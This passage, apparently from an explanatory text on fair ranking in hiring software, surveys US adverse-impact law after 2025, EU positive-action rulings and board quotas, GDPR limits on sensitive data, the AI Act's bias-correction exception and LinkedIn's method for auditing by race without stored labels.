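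Federal enforcement of the adverse-impact rules weakened in 2025. An executive order in April told agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending adverse-impact complaints. In December the Department of Justice removed the concept from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to cover adverse impact explicitly, did not change, so rejected applicants can still bring their own cases. The ban on adjusting test scores also remains. The 2025 changes therefore reduced the pressure on employers to avoid unequal results but did not make it easier to correct them with a constraint.

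### Positive action and sensitive data in the European Union

European Union law is more permissive. The 2024 Spanish law quotes Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets member states give specific advantages to the under-represented sex in working life. In *Badeck* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German state's rule that, in fields where women were under-represented, interviews should go to at least as many qualified women as men, or to all the qualified women. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave a university post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. These rulings make an equal-representation rule easier to defend for a shortlist than for the final choice.

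Rules for company boards follow the same approach. A 2022 EU directive sets targets for listed companies, and Spain's version requires at least 40 per cent of board members to come from the less represented sex. The minimum is the whole number closest to 40 per cent, so a board of eleven needs four, or 36 per cent. A company that misses the target must compare candidates by criteria set in advance and prefer the candidate from the less represented sex only if the two are equally qualified. In the running example, the rule with d = 1 replaces a candidate who scored 88 with one who scored 78. The board rule would allow that exchange only if the company considered the two equally qualified.

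A constraint also needs group labels, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, with limited exceptions such as explicit consent. These restrictions do not cover sex or age, so an employer can more easily balance a shortlist by sex than by ethnicity.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include hiring software. A provider may use the restricted data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not work. The provider must limit access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. The exception suits a developer who tests a scoring model or adjusts its formula, but not a re-ranker, which needs labels for every list. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems,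 so a designer should check the current text before relying on it.

Only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity. According to Behzad and colleagues, the company estimates the probabilities of members' race or ethnicity from names, locations and survey answers, encrypts and combines them, and discards them straight after the measurement. LinkedIn can therefore audit its systems by race but has no stored labels for re-ranking people.
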